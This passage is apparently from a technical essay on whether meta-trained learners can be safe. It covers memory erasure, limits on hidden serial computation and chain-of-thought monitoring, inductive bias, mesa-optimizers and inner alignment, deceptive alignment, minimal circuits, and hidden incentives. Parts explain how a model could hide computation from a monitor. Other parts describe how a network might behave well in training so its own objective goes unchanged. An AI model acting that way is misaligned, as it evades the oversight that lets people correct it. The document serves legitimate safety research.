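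The argument doesn't apply when a fixed mechanism outside the learner checks every output and can override it, because flipping the learner's output can't undo a later check. It also assumes that a simple change is enough to make the learner harmful, which may be false when the constraint limits what the learner can learn.

The binary example also shows this second gap. In it, 81 algorithms never learn the predictor "flip the input". Flipping their outputs makes 65 of them break the constraint, because it turns "copy the input" into "flip the input". The other 16 learn only constant answers, and flipping a constant gives another constant. A language model that has no knowledge of pathogens is similar to these 16, since no simple change to its outputs would supply that knowledge.

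### Removing memory between episodes

A learner's limits can rule out a harmful behavior if that behavior needs a resource the learner lacks. For example, suppose a learner has frozen weights and erases its activations and context after every episode, such as a game or a conversation. Its outputs depend only on the current episode, so it can't gradually build up information about a user over several conversations. This is true for every setting of its weights, including unsafe ones.

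The guarantee fails if the learner can store information outside its activations. If it can write a note to a file and read the file in the next conversation, it has memory across episodes even though its activations were erased. A user who pastes in an old conversation also gives it this memory.

Erasing memory also removes useful learning. An assistant would forget its users' preferences, the state of a long project, and the previous day's corrections, so a restriction meant to improve safety could cause it to repeat the same mistake every day. In reinforcement learning, a recurrent meta-learner such as RL² whose memory was erased after each episode could no longer use one attempt at a task to improve the next.

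### Limiting hidden computation

Some harms might require a long computation in which each step depends on the last. An ordinary transformer can't do much of this without writing tokens. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure the longest chain of operations a model can perform without passing through anything people can read, such as a token in its chain of thought. They calculate that this chain is at most 11,662 simple operations long for Google's Gemma 3 27B.

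Their example of a task that needs depth is planning in a Markov decision process, a standard way to represent choosing actions when outcomes are uncertain. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits can't solve it if their depth grows only logarithmically with the problem's size. A model that had to work out an elaborate harmful plan from scratch would then have to do some of the work in its chain of thought, where a monitor might notice it.

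This exposes the harm but doesn't make it impossible. To exclude it, a developer would have to forbid intermediate steps or limit their number. Without intermediate steps, the model also can't do any useful task outside TC⁰. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that limiting the number of steps also puts some problems out of reach. For example, some problems are solvable with about $n^{2.1}$ steps but not with any fixed multiple of $n^2$. The theorem covers any reasonable limit that grows at least as fast as $n$, under assumptions similar to Merrill and Sabharwal's. It doesn't show that the problems put out of reach include the dangerous ones.

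A developer could instead allow a long chain of thought but keep the hidden depth low. This rules out some designs that might be more capable or efficient. In latent reasoning, such as the continuous chain of thought that Li and colleagues use, a model feeds vectors back into itself instead of readable tokens. This multiplies the hidden depth by the number of such steps, so a thousand steps would raise the bound for Gemma 3 27B to about 11.7 million. If a model can also store unreadable vectors in a memory that persists between queries, Brown-Cohen and colleagues can't bound the depth from the model's size and input length, though readable memory doesn't cause this problem.

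So far, hidden depth has grown slowly in models whose designs are public. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, used a similar measure and found no open-source chain-of-thought model with a depth above 17,000. They warn that looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly, could add as much depth as years of ordinary scaling.

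Sheffield and colleagues also discuss GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, whose chain of thought is much harder to monitor than those of its predecessors. OpenAI's chief scientist has said Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The researchers think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's previous models, but they don't know whether depth made its chain of thought harder to monitor.

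A chain of thought can be uninformative even when hidden depth is low. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately exclude from their measure whether ordinary training has garbled the text, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers can in principle hide computation in innocent-looking text.

It is also unclear how much depth any real harm requires. The theorems describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they can't show that a particular plan needs more than 11,662 operations. Some harms need very little depth. Reversing a refusal takes one gate, and a model that had memorised a harmful plan in training could recall it without planning.

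## Does the existence of unsafe learners mean that training will find one?

Universal meta-learners can represent unsafe learners, but this doesn't imply that the learner produced by training is unsafe or eventually will be. Training selects one of the learners that the meta-learner can represent, and we can't infer which one from the fact that some of them are unsafe.

In the binary example, 240 of the 256 learning algorithms break the refusal rule "answer 0 whenever $x^*$ is 1". If meta-training picked a learner at random, it would pick an unsafe one about 94% of the time. But meta-training favours learners that score well on its tasks, so the odds depend on the tasks:

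| Training tasks | Learners with the best possible score | Number of these that break the rule |
|---|---|---|
| "Always 0" and "always 1", equally common | 1 | 1 |
| "Always 0" (two thirds of tasks) and "flip the input" (one third) | 4 | 2 |
| "Always 0" and "flip the input" as before, but 10% of the labels in the datasets are wrong | 1 | 0 |

When every task has a constant answer, the only best learner is "repeat the label", which breaks the rule that the answer to the input 1 must be 0. The tasks "always 0" and "flip the input" both obey the rule, so when training uses only these two, the example $x = 1$, $y = 1$ never occurs. What a learner does after seeing that example then has no effect on its score, and four learners tie for best. After seeing it, two of the four answer 1 to $x^* = 1$, a request they should refuse. If training labels are occasionally wrong, the example does occur,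 and the correct answer to $x^* = 1$ is still 0. Only one best learner remains, and it obeys the rule.

The class contains the same 256 learners in all three cases, so predicting which one training will produce also requires a premise about what training selects.

### An argument that no useful network is safe

Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, a preprint, makes the inference from class to member explicitly. Yao counts a failure as catastrophic when a tiny change to the input causes a large change in behaviour. The central proof has three premises:

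1. Almost every smooth function is full of singularities, which produce such failures. Yao attributes this to a theorem by the mathematician Hassler Whitney.
2. Real-world tasks require functions of this kind. The evidence is that neural networks have adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered imperceptibly so that the network gets them wrong.
3. A universal approximator can approximate any continuous function, including these unstable ones.

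Yao concludes that "any useful universal approximator must exhibit dense catastrophic failures". "Dense" means that every region of inputs, however small, contains one.

The premise about singularities misstates Whitney's theorem, which concerns smooth maps from one plane to another. The singularities of a typical map of this kind are folds, which lie along curves, and cusps, which are isolated points on those curves, so they are not dense. The one-variable case, where a singularity is a point with slope 0, shows why they couldn't be. The slope of a smooth function varies continuously, so if every interval contained a singularity, the slope would be 0 everywhere and the function would be constant, which is neither typical nor unstable.

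Singularities are also different from instabilities. The function $x^2$ has a singularity at 0, where moving the input by 0.01 changes the output by only 0.0001. At $x = 5$ it has no singularity, but the same move changes the output by about 0.1.

Adversarial examples are better evidence, but they don't support the premise about tasks. If an imperceptible change to a photograph of a dog makes a classifier answer "truck", the correct answer is still "dog", so the fault is in the network rather than the task. Adversarial examples do show that many trained networks are unstable, but researchers learned this by testing the networks, not from the approximation theorem.

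The last step goes from what a universal approximator can do to what it must do. A universal class also contains the function $x/2$, which halves every disturbance to its input, so the same reasoning would prove that every universal approximator must be perfectly stable.

Yao could reply that useful networks need sharp boundaries somewhere, since a classifier has to change its answer at some point between "dog" and "truck". That is true, but these boundaries don't make the failures dense. If a classifier of numbers between 0 and 1 has a single cut-off at 0.5, only 2% of inputs lie within 0.01 of the cut-off.

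### Yao's numerical bounds

Yao also gives a formula for how much of the input space can be safe. For a network with $C$ parameters, $d$ inputs and disturbances of size $\delta$, the safe share is supposed to be at most

$$e^{-\alpha C/\delta^d},$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. This bound changes in the wrong direction. A network that tolerates every disturbance up to 0.1 also tolerates every disturbance up to 0.01, so the safe share can only grow as $\delta$ shrinks. In Yao's formula it falls towards zero. The formula also omits how large a change in output counts as a failure. Multiplying a network's output weights by a small enough number would prevent any such change without altering $C$.

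In one worked example, Yao calculates that over 40% of the input space is catastrophically unstable for a network with 100 ReLU units and two inputs. Yao counts inputs as unstable if they are close to the lines where units switch on or off. The slope of the network's output changes at those lines, but the output doesn't jump.

Another calculation limits safe networks with two inputs to about 0.00003 parameters. Yao concludes that no non-trivial network is safe. A more natural interpretation is that the bound is wrong, because a one-parameter network that halves its first input is stable everywhere.

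Towards the end of the preprint, Yao acknowledges that training is biased towards regions of the parameter space that are locally stable and perform well on the training data. The proof doesn't account for this bias. Yao adds that the bias guarantees nothing outside the training distribution, which is correct and doesn't depend on any of the theorems.

### Universality doesn't imply safety either

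A universal meta-learner can also represent a safe learner, but that doesn't guarantee that training on good tasks will produce one. In the table above, the tasks "always 0" and "flip the input" both satisfy the refusal rule, and 16 safe learners are available, yet half of the best-scoring learners are unsafe.

A similar gap separates "transformers can implement gradient descent" from "trained transformers implement gradient descent", as Ahn, Cheng and colleagues point out in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023). Researchers therefore have to study training itself, and for simple tasks they have found out a good deal about which learners it produces. (Training's tendency to prefer some learners over others that fit the same tasks is called its inductive bias.)

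### Meta-training as Bayesian prediction

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give a general account of what meta-training aims at when the learner has fixed weights and a memory. Each training sequence comes from a hidden task $\theta$, which occurs with probability $P(\theta)$. The network predicts each item $x_t$ from the earlier items $x_{<t}$, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the item that actually came next. The predictor with the lowest average loss is

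$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t}).$$

This is Bayesian prediction, which averages the predictions for all the tasks, weighting each task by its probability given the data so far.

Suppose each sequence consists of tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and all biases are equally likely. After $h$ heads in $t$ tosses, the best estimate of the probability of heads is $(h+1)/(t+2)$, so two heads in three tosses give 60%. The network isn't given this formula or the coin's bias. It can reduce its loss only by using the earlier tosses, and as its loss approaches the minimum, its predictions must approach the formula's.

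*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) restates the conditions for this result. The network must be expressive enough to represent the Bayesian predictor, and meta-training must fully converge.

Even a perfect Bayesian predictor is only as safe as its tasks make it, as the constant tasks in the binary example show.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 tasks simple enough for them to calculate the best possible behaviour. Ten involved predicting random sequences. The other four were two-armed bandits, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers with unknown payoffs. The team trained LSTMs on episodes of 20 steps, with 10 training runs per task. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the Bayes-optimal agents, and different runs on the same task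 converged to the same behaviour.

Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the network and the Bayesian agent by learning to translate each into the other. The Bayesian agent could reproduce the network's outputs from translated network states. The reverse translation was less reliable, especially in its outputs. They suspect that the networks store more information than the task requires. A Bayesian agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, because only the counts matter, but a network may be in a different state after each, because training does not penalize it for keeping the order. Two networks can therefore match the same Bayesian agent on every training task and still retain different information about their data.

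*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) later extended the comparison to harder sequences, whose statistics change without warning. It reports that trained networks could match two general Bayesian predictors on this data.

Mikulik and colleagues warn that in more complex cases the network may be unable to represent the best policy, or training may not converge to it. The theory provides little information about what kind of suboptimal learner would then result.

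### Gradient descent as the result of training

Ahn and colleagues studied a transformer with one linear attention layer, meta-trained on random linear regression problems. They proved that the layer with the lowest possible loss performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix before taking the step. Here the matrix shortens the step in directions where the inputs vary more.

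If each input consists of $d$ independent numbers with variance 1 and the prompt contains $n$ examples, the matrix reduces to a single step size,

$$\frac{n}{n + d + 1}.$$

With one-number inputs, this is 0.5 for two examples and 0.9 for 18, so the best learner makes smaller updates when it has little data. A single layer can also represent the runaway learner described earlier, but that learner has a much higher loss, so the proof rules it out as the result of successful training. According to Ahn and colleagues, another team proved soon afterwards that gradient descent on a single layer converges to this optimum.

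Like the earlier recurrent learner with a fixed step size, this one can fail when inputs are larger than those in training. If the inputs are three times as large and there are many examples, the single step goes nine times as far as it should. If the true slope is 2, the estimate is then about 18, which is much worse than not learning.

For deeper transformers, the proofs are weaker. Except in a restricted two-layer case, they concern critical points, which are weight settings where the gradient of the loss is zero. At some of these points, the transformer performs several steps of preconditioned gradient descent, but a critical point may not be the best setting or the one that training reaches. In an experiment with three layers, the trained weights did have the predicted structure.

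In *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) worked in the other direction and extracted an algorithm from trained weights. They trained transformers to fill in a missing block of a matrix, typically a 2-by-2 block of a 20-by-20 matrix. The matrix followed a pattern simple enough that the visible entries determined the hidden ones, apart from noise that the researchers added half of the time.

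They trained transformers under three conditions: without restrictions, with attention passed through a narrow bottleneck, and with the data divided among several machines. They then removed small weights, grouped similar ones and checked that performance didn't suffer. In the unrestricted case, reducing eight attention heads per layer to one made little difference, and three numbers per layer described nearly everything that remained.

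The same short update rule, which the researchers called EAGLE, emerged under all three conditions. At each layer, its results matched the transformer's to within a mean squared difference of 0.0006, averaged over 10 training runs. The rule resembles a classical method for inverting matrices, and on difficult problems it needs far fewer steps than ordinary gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues had already found a version of it for problems in which the missing block is a single number.

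So transformers trained separately, under different restrictions, learned the same algorithm out of the many they could represent. This is strong evidence that training tends to produce the same algorithm, at least for this family of problems.

However, the trained network can differ from the written algorithm on matrices of a different scale from those in training. EAGLE divides each update by the square of the matrix's largest singular value, which measures how far the matrix can stretch a vector. The written algorithm recalculates this value for each problem, but the trained weights contain a constant that suits the training matrices. If a new matrix's entries were twice as large, the first layer's update would be four times too strong. With the constants that Lutz and colleagues report, the layer would roughly triple the largest singular value instead of shrinking it. Proofs about the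 written algorithm therefore don't automatically apply to the network on such matrices.

### How many tasks it takes to learn generally

In these studies, new training tasks were practically unlimited. When tasks are limited, a network can do well by memorising them and identifying which one it has been given. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of tasks to see when a transformer stops doing this.

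Each task was a linear regression problem with inputs of eight numbers, up to 16 examples and noisy labels. The researchers drew a fixed set of tasks from a normal distribution and trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million sequences generated from them. They compared its predictions with those of two ideal learners. The first is the Bayesian learner for the training set, which knows the training tasks and averages them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better. It has the lowest possible training loss. The second is ridge regression, which is best when the task could be any draw from the normal distribution.

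A one-dimensional case shows how differently these learners respond to data. Suppose the training tasks were lines through the origin with slopes 1 and 3, and a new task has slope 5. With the noise level from the study, this is what the two learners estimate after seeing the example $x = 1$, $y = 5$ repeatedly:

| Examples seen | Estimate of the learner that averages known tasks | Estimate of ridge regression |
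|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 4.44 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 4.88 |

The learner that averages known tasks can't go beyond 3, however much data it gets. It can't learn a dangerous skill that was missing from its training tasks, but it also can't follow a correction that requires something new.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the learner that averages the training tasks, doing very well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The researchers found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, training on more data from the same tasks made the transformer more like the averaging learner, and above it, more like ridge regression.

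The transformer's behaviour above 64 tasks is a partial exception to the Bayesian account, because it no longer fully minimised its training loss. It did slightly worse on the training tasks than a learner that minimised the loss would have, but much better on new tasks. The loss alone can't explain why training produced the more general learner, so something else about the network or the training procedure must contribute. Raventós and colleagues found that stronger weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, lowered the threshold considerably, while adding layers or making them wider raised it. A larger model may therefore need a more varied set of tasks before it learns generally.

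The number of tasks also depends on how meta-training is set up, so developers can't determine it from the dataset alone. In the Omniglot experiment by Yin and colleagues, keeping each character's label the same throughout meta-training was enough to make MAML ignore its examples.

The transformer had learned to handle new regression tasks, but those tasks and their inputs came from the same normal distribution used in training. The experiment therefore gives no reason to expect the transformer to perform ridge regression on inputs ten times as large, or on labels chosen to mislead it.

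### Data from outside the training distribution

The Bayesian account does not cover some data. In the binary example with the tasks "always 0" and "flip the input" and no labelling mistakes, both tasks give the example $x = 1$, $y = 1$ a probability of zero. Working out which task is more likely means dividing zero by zero, so Bayes' rule gives no answer, but a trained network will still produce one. Ortega and colleagues note that a network's behaviour on combinations of input and memory that never occurred in training depends on how well it generalises, especially when sequences are longer than those in training. However, the networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained on 20-step episodes continued to behave well for 30 steps.

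Ordinary meta-training, even when done well, doesn't make a learner cautious when its data look unfamiliar, so designers have to train for that caution. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), ordinary meta-training falls short because a Bayes-optimal agent acts in new situations as if it knew how uncertain they were, and maximizes only its average reward. The paper proposes changes to meta-training that make agents respond differently when they lack knowledge, and reports that these changes worked in simple decision-making experiments.

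A proof can extend beyond the training distribution if it establishes exactly which algorithm training produces. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, trained a softmax attention layer to imitate one step of ordinary gradient descent on classification problems. They proved that the layer converges to a slightly different algorithm that also rescales the gradient. Under certain assumptions, applying the trained layer repeatedly gives a learner whose error on new distributions shrinks roughly in proportion to $d/n$. But the new problems must still be solvable by a linear rule, and the proof covers only a single trained layer with a simplified input format.

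All of these studies used tasks for which researchers already knew a good algorithm, such as predicting coin tosses, fitting lines or completing matrices. On such tasks, training repeatedly produces much the same learner, and the unsafe alternatives do not matter if they score badly. For the mixture of text and tasks that trains a language model, nobody can write down the ideal learner and compare the model with it. Developers also cannot list every kind of prompt that training left out, as we can in the binary example. Learners that score equally well in training may behave differently on those prompts, perhaps because they pursue different objectives that agree on the training data.

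## How could a learned learner turn out unsafe?

### Learners that tie in training

Meta-training scores a learner only on the tasks and datasets that it samples. Learners that differ only on other tasks or datasets therefore get the same score, as four did in the binary example. In the earlier example where the learner's input is 65 bits long, a trillion training cases would cover at most one input in 37 million, and the learner's answers to the rest would not affect its score.

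The training score also doesn't depend on what a learner does after the last step of an episode. If every episode has 20 steps, a learner that follows corrections for 20 steps and then ignores them gets the same score as one that always follows them.

When learners perform equally well in training, inductive bias determines which one training produces. Many of them would simply make mistakes on unfamiliar data. Safety researchers worry more about a learner that stays competent there but works towards the wrong goal.

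### An objective that training didn't choose

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) explains how training could produce such a system. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is one example. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle well but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. A trained network that is itself an optimizer is called a mesa-optimizer. Its objective is the mesa-objective, and the objective that training uses to score the network is the base objective.

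The argument begins with the claim that training may favour networks that search. Hubinger and colleagues support it with a toy model in which the training process has $P$ bits of "optimization power", where one bit halves the set of remaining options. The network must cope with $N$ situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training can spend its power on tuning the network for each situation, or it can spend $f(x)$ bits on building a search process that contributes $x$ bits in whatever situation arises. The best choice of $x$ maximises

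$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose that $P$ is 10,000 and that a search process costs $f(x) = x^2$, a formula chosen here for illustration:

| Situations ($N$) | Best $x$ | Bits per situation with search | Bits per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

Search hardly matters with 10 situations, but it accounts for all the performance with 1,000. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model rests on many questionable assumptions. Real situations also tend to have a lot in common, so one good heuristic can serve many of them, which weakens the case for search.

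Simplicity may also favour search. A list of every turn through a long maze takes more space than a short program that finds a path through any maze. If training tends to produce compact solutions, it might produce the general program even when it has used only one maze.

Other considerations make learned search less likely. A limit on running time favours ready-made heuristics, and so does using far more computation to train a model than to run it. Hubinger and colleagues took this to be normal in 2019, though it has become less so with models that reason at length before answering. Gradient descent must also reach a search algorithm through small improvements, and a partial search algorithm may be useless.

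The next step is that a network that searches needs some objective to rank its options, and programmers don't write this objective. In the notation of Hubinger and colleagues, training looks for the parameters

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \quad \text{where} \quad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big].$$

The network picks the policy $\pi_\theta$ that does best on its mesa-objective, and training then scores that policy on the base objective. The mesa-objective affects the score only through the policy, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behaviour get the same score.

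The two objectives therefore need to agree only on the training data. If an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent with the second objective would navigate skilfully to the furniture. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) compares this problem to a classifier that learned "white means dog" because the rule worked on its training pictures. It adds that mesa-optimizers could also arise in models trained to predict the next word.

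Hubinger and colleagues call the task of making the mesa-objective match the base objective the inner alignment problem. They expect a mismatch partly because many objectives fit the training data but few match the intended one, so most mesa-optimizers that do well in training would have the wrong objective. Like inferring that a learner is unsafe because most of the 256 are, this argument counts the possibilities without considering which ones training is more likely to produce.

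Their other reasons do concern which objectives training tends to produce. A stand-in for the base objective can be simpler to represent and take less computation to pursue. A child who cares directly about pain learns quickly not to stub a toe, whereas one who cared only about spreading genes would have to work out that stubbed toes slightly reduce the chance of having children decades later. A cleaning robot's learned objective might similarly be the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. The easiest way to get dust in training is to clean the floor, but in a home it might be to vacuum the soil out of a potted plant. These arguments are more relevant than the count, but they are informal, and we can't tell from them how often training produces a stand-in.

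Hubinger and colleagues were most concerned about deceptive alignment. A network that has its own objective and knows enough about its training might perform well on the base objective so that training doesn't change its own. More training tasks of the same kind would not expose such a network, because it would do well on those too.

### What meta-learning adds

It is an open question whether ordinary training will produce a search process at all. But the outer loop in meta-learning is meant to produce a learner, which Hubinger and colleagues count as an optimizer because it searches for parameters that do well on some objective. They considered meta-trained recurrent agents the closest existing systems to mesa-optimizers.

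Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023) argues that reinforcement learning often produces an inner learner even when nobody intends it to. It lists four conditions: the agent observes information about reward, observes information about its past actions, has a memory, and trains on a distribution of tasks. Most reinforcement learning meets all four. Even a single maze counts as a distribution of tasks if the agent starts from random positions, and an agent without internal memory can sometimes use its surroundings as memory.

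A learner can also go wrong in a way that a fixed policy can't, because it has to work out from new data what it should be doing. Suppose a meta-trained agent explores mazes where reaching the exit always brings a reward and rings a bell. One possible learner repeats actions that led to the reward, and another repeats actions that led to the bell. Both do equally well in training. In a building where a bell rings in the kitchen, the second learner would find more efficient routes to the kitchen with experience, while a fixed policy with a similar flaw wouldn't learn new ways to reach the bell.

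Conjecture is mainly concerned about agents that plan, and doesn't consider an inner learner dangerous in itself. It argues that planning will probably emerge as inner learners grow, partly because the ideal Bayesian agent weighs actions across several possible worlds. But it concedes that agents might learn quick heuristics that approximate the result without planning, and it calls the behavioural evidence for learned planning weak.

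### The dispute over Botvinick's agents

Matt Botvinick, then director of neuroscience research at DeepMind, said in an interview that his group had trained a recurrent network by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks. To the researchers' surprise, the network began running a second reinforcement-learning algorithm in its activations. They concluded that this happens whenever reinforcement learning trains the weights of a system with memory on similar tasks.

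They thought the brain might work the same way, with the dopamine system training the prefrontal cortex to run a learning algorithm of its own. As part of the evidence, they simulated an experiment in which monkeys earned juice by looking at one of two images, while the chance of juice from each image kept changing. The network did about as well as the monkeys, and it continued to improve after its weights were fixed.

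Adam Scholl summarised the interview in a 2020 forum post, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*. Some readers took it as evidence that mesa-optimizers are likely and hard to avoid. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the result was basic reinforcement-learning theory. When an agent doesn't know which of several levers gives the most reward, any good policy has to depend on the rewards so far, so successful training will produce a policy that uses them. Shah accepted that one could describe this either as conditioning on observations or as learning, but he objected that readers had changed their minds because of something they could have predicted.

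Both descriptions fit an agent that keeps four counts in its activations, the wins and losses for each of two levers, and uses them to decide which lever to pull. This procedure is a learning algorithm, since the agent does better with experience. It is also a fixed function of the agent's observations, which is how the definition $g(D, x^*)$ treats every learning algorithm.

It was harder to tell whether such an agent searches. Shah argued that good behaviour doesn't show this, because a network could have memorised what to do. Hubinger agreed that the result was not new evidence for mesa-optimization, since it revealed nothing about the network's internal structure. Another commenter suggested that a similar task might need only a simple rule, such as usually choosing the image with the best rewards over the last ten steps and occasionally choosing at random.

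Researchers in this field generally argue that the networks do more than follow the latest winner, and that their activations track the quantities a Bayesian agent would need. The comparison of internal states by Mikulik and colleagues, described above, supports this view for simple bandits, but a network could track those quantities without searching through plans.

Scholl doubted that a meta-trained agent could quickly find its way out of unfamiliar mazes without doing something one could reasonably call searching. Shah replied that if "search" is that broad, every generally intelligent agent trained in this way is a mesa-optimizer by definition, so no experiment could make the claim more or less likely. If "search" has the narrower meaning of explicitly comparing options, only examining the network's internals could settle whether the agent searches.

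I think Shah has the better of this exchange as far as the evidence goes.

### Could the smallest circuit be deceptive?

If an unwanted search process takes up space, developers might hope to exclude it by favouring small networks. In *Open question* (2018), Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can contain a "daemon", an older word for an unwanted inner optimizer. The hope was that any gates serving the daemon's own ends could be removed, leaving a smaller circuit that still solved the problem.

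In June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that a circuit of minimal size or depth can't be a mesa-optimizer, or daemon. They called the conjecture speculative, and it is difficult to prove. If a daemon's workings are thoroughly scrambled, no efficient procedure can turn the circuit into a smaller one that still solves the problem, so a proof can't rely on an efficient recipe for removing daemons.

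Three months later, Hubinger argued for nearly the opposite in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* The argument is that if the fastest way to solve some family of tasks is to run machine learning to find a good policy, and this produces deceptive behaviour on one of those tasks, then there is a natural task whose minimal circuit also behaves deceptively. The smallest circuit for a varied family of tasks may be one that learns, and its small size doesn't guarantee that what it learns is safe.

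One commenter pointed out that the proof uses no property of deception, so it would work equally well for any other property of the learned policy. The proof assumes that learning produces deception and shows only that choosing the smallest circuit doesn't filter it out. Other commenters doubted the premise that search gives the smallest circuit for the tasks people actually use. Gradient descent also works with a network of fixed size rather than looking for the smallest circuit.

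Another example from the exchange doesn't depend on learning. Suppose the task is to imitate a powerful agent that sometimes makes random mistakes. A minimal circuit that imitates it well enough would leave out the mistakes, since memorising them takes extra gates. The circuit would pursue the agent's goals more effectively than the agent itself does. The unwanted goals here come from the task, not from the preference for small circuits.

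### Optimizers found inside trained networks

Researchers can now test some of these questions by studying the internals of networks. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers only to predict the next item in a sequence. This is closer to how language models are trained than the setup in earlier experiments, where each prompt was explicitly a small learning problem. The sequences came from artificial dynamical systems, where a fixed rule turns each state into the next.

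They hypothesised that the transformer fits a small model to the sequence as it reads. If $s_t$ is the item at step $t$, the small model predicts that the next item will be $\Phi s_t$, and the transformer adjusts $\Phi$ to reduce

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'}\|^2.$$

For the sequence 1, 2, 4, the pairs of neighbours are $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, the same two examples as in the earlier attention layer. Gradient steps again approach a slope of 2, so the predicted next number is 8.

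An attention layer can take such a step only if each token also contains the item before it, which the researchers' input tokens didn't. They therefore predicted that training would create a layer that copies each item into the next token. After training, a simple linear decoder could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output. When the researchers hid part of the system's state, so that a good prediction needed a longer history, the decoder could recover items from further back.

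Successful decoding shows that the information is present, but not that the later layers use it for gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues conclude from their wider analysis that the trained transformers do optimise an objective in context. They call this mesa-optimization, and it fits the technical definition well because an inner process has its own objective.

That inner objective can also differ from the training objective, at least in theory. Suppose the small model is purely linear and the sequence is 2, 4, 16, where each item is the square of the one before. The value of $\Phi$ that minimises $L_t$ is 3.6, so the prediction is 57.6, although the next item is 256. The inner optimizer does badly on the objective its designers cared about even though it has done as well as possible on its own. This error isn't dangerous, because the inner objective is only to fit past data and gives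 the network no incentive to influence anything.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) draws the same distinction and argues that regression in context isn't agentic behaviour. It describes a recurrent network that learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, through ordinary reinforcement learning without a built-in planner. The researchers identified groups of activations that represent paths and worked out how the network extends them into plans. Intervening on these activations had more effect than intervening based on earlier decoders, which had also picked up activations that only correlated with the plan. The researchers also found a learned value function, and conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist.

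This is much better evidence than the behaviour of Botvinick's agents, because it concerns the mechanism itself. It is less clear whether the network meets the 2019 definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective, because the network's preference for shorter paths is implicit in how its plans develop. More importantly for safety, evidence of planning doesn't show that the goal is wrong, since a Sokoban network that plans how to get boxes onto targets is doing what its designers wanted.

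Other work on games also suggests that networks can learn to plan, but it makes weaker claims. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes its evidence as suggestive of a search-based planner. Its agent seems to plan routes for the boxes first and then fill in its own movements, and most of its planning mistakes about movement occur in this second step. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) follows up earlier evidence that a chess network takes future moves into account. Looking ahead is part of planning, but finding it in a network doesn't show what the network would aim for in situations unlike its training.

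### Incentives that an outer loop can reveal

An outer loop can produce unwanted behaviour even when the system inside it is too simple to search or to have an objective. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that can improve their scores by changing the data they see later, in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks better by understanding its users or by making their tastes more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited capacity and experience. They tested whether meta-learning could reveal such incentives.

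Their outer loop was population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. Every $T$ steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly alters settings such as the learning rate.

In the first test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so predicting 0 for each minimises its current expected squared error. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will have no variance at the next step, which reduces the later expected error by the amount of variance removed. Raising the prediction from 0 to just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected error. A learner that looks ahead therefore gains from raising it if the variance removed is above 0.25, while one that minimises only its current error would not gain.

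The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the immediate reward by 0.5 but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. The designers set the inner loop to count only the current reward, so they wanted the agent to defect. Cooperating counts as failure because the agent gives up reward now to improve its own future circumstances.

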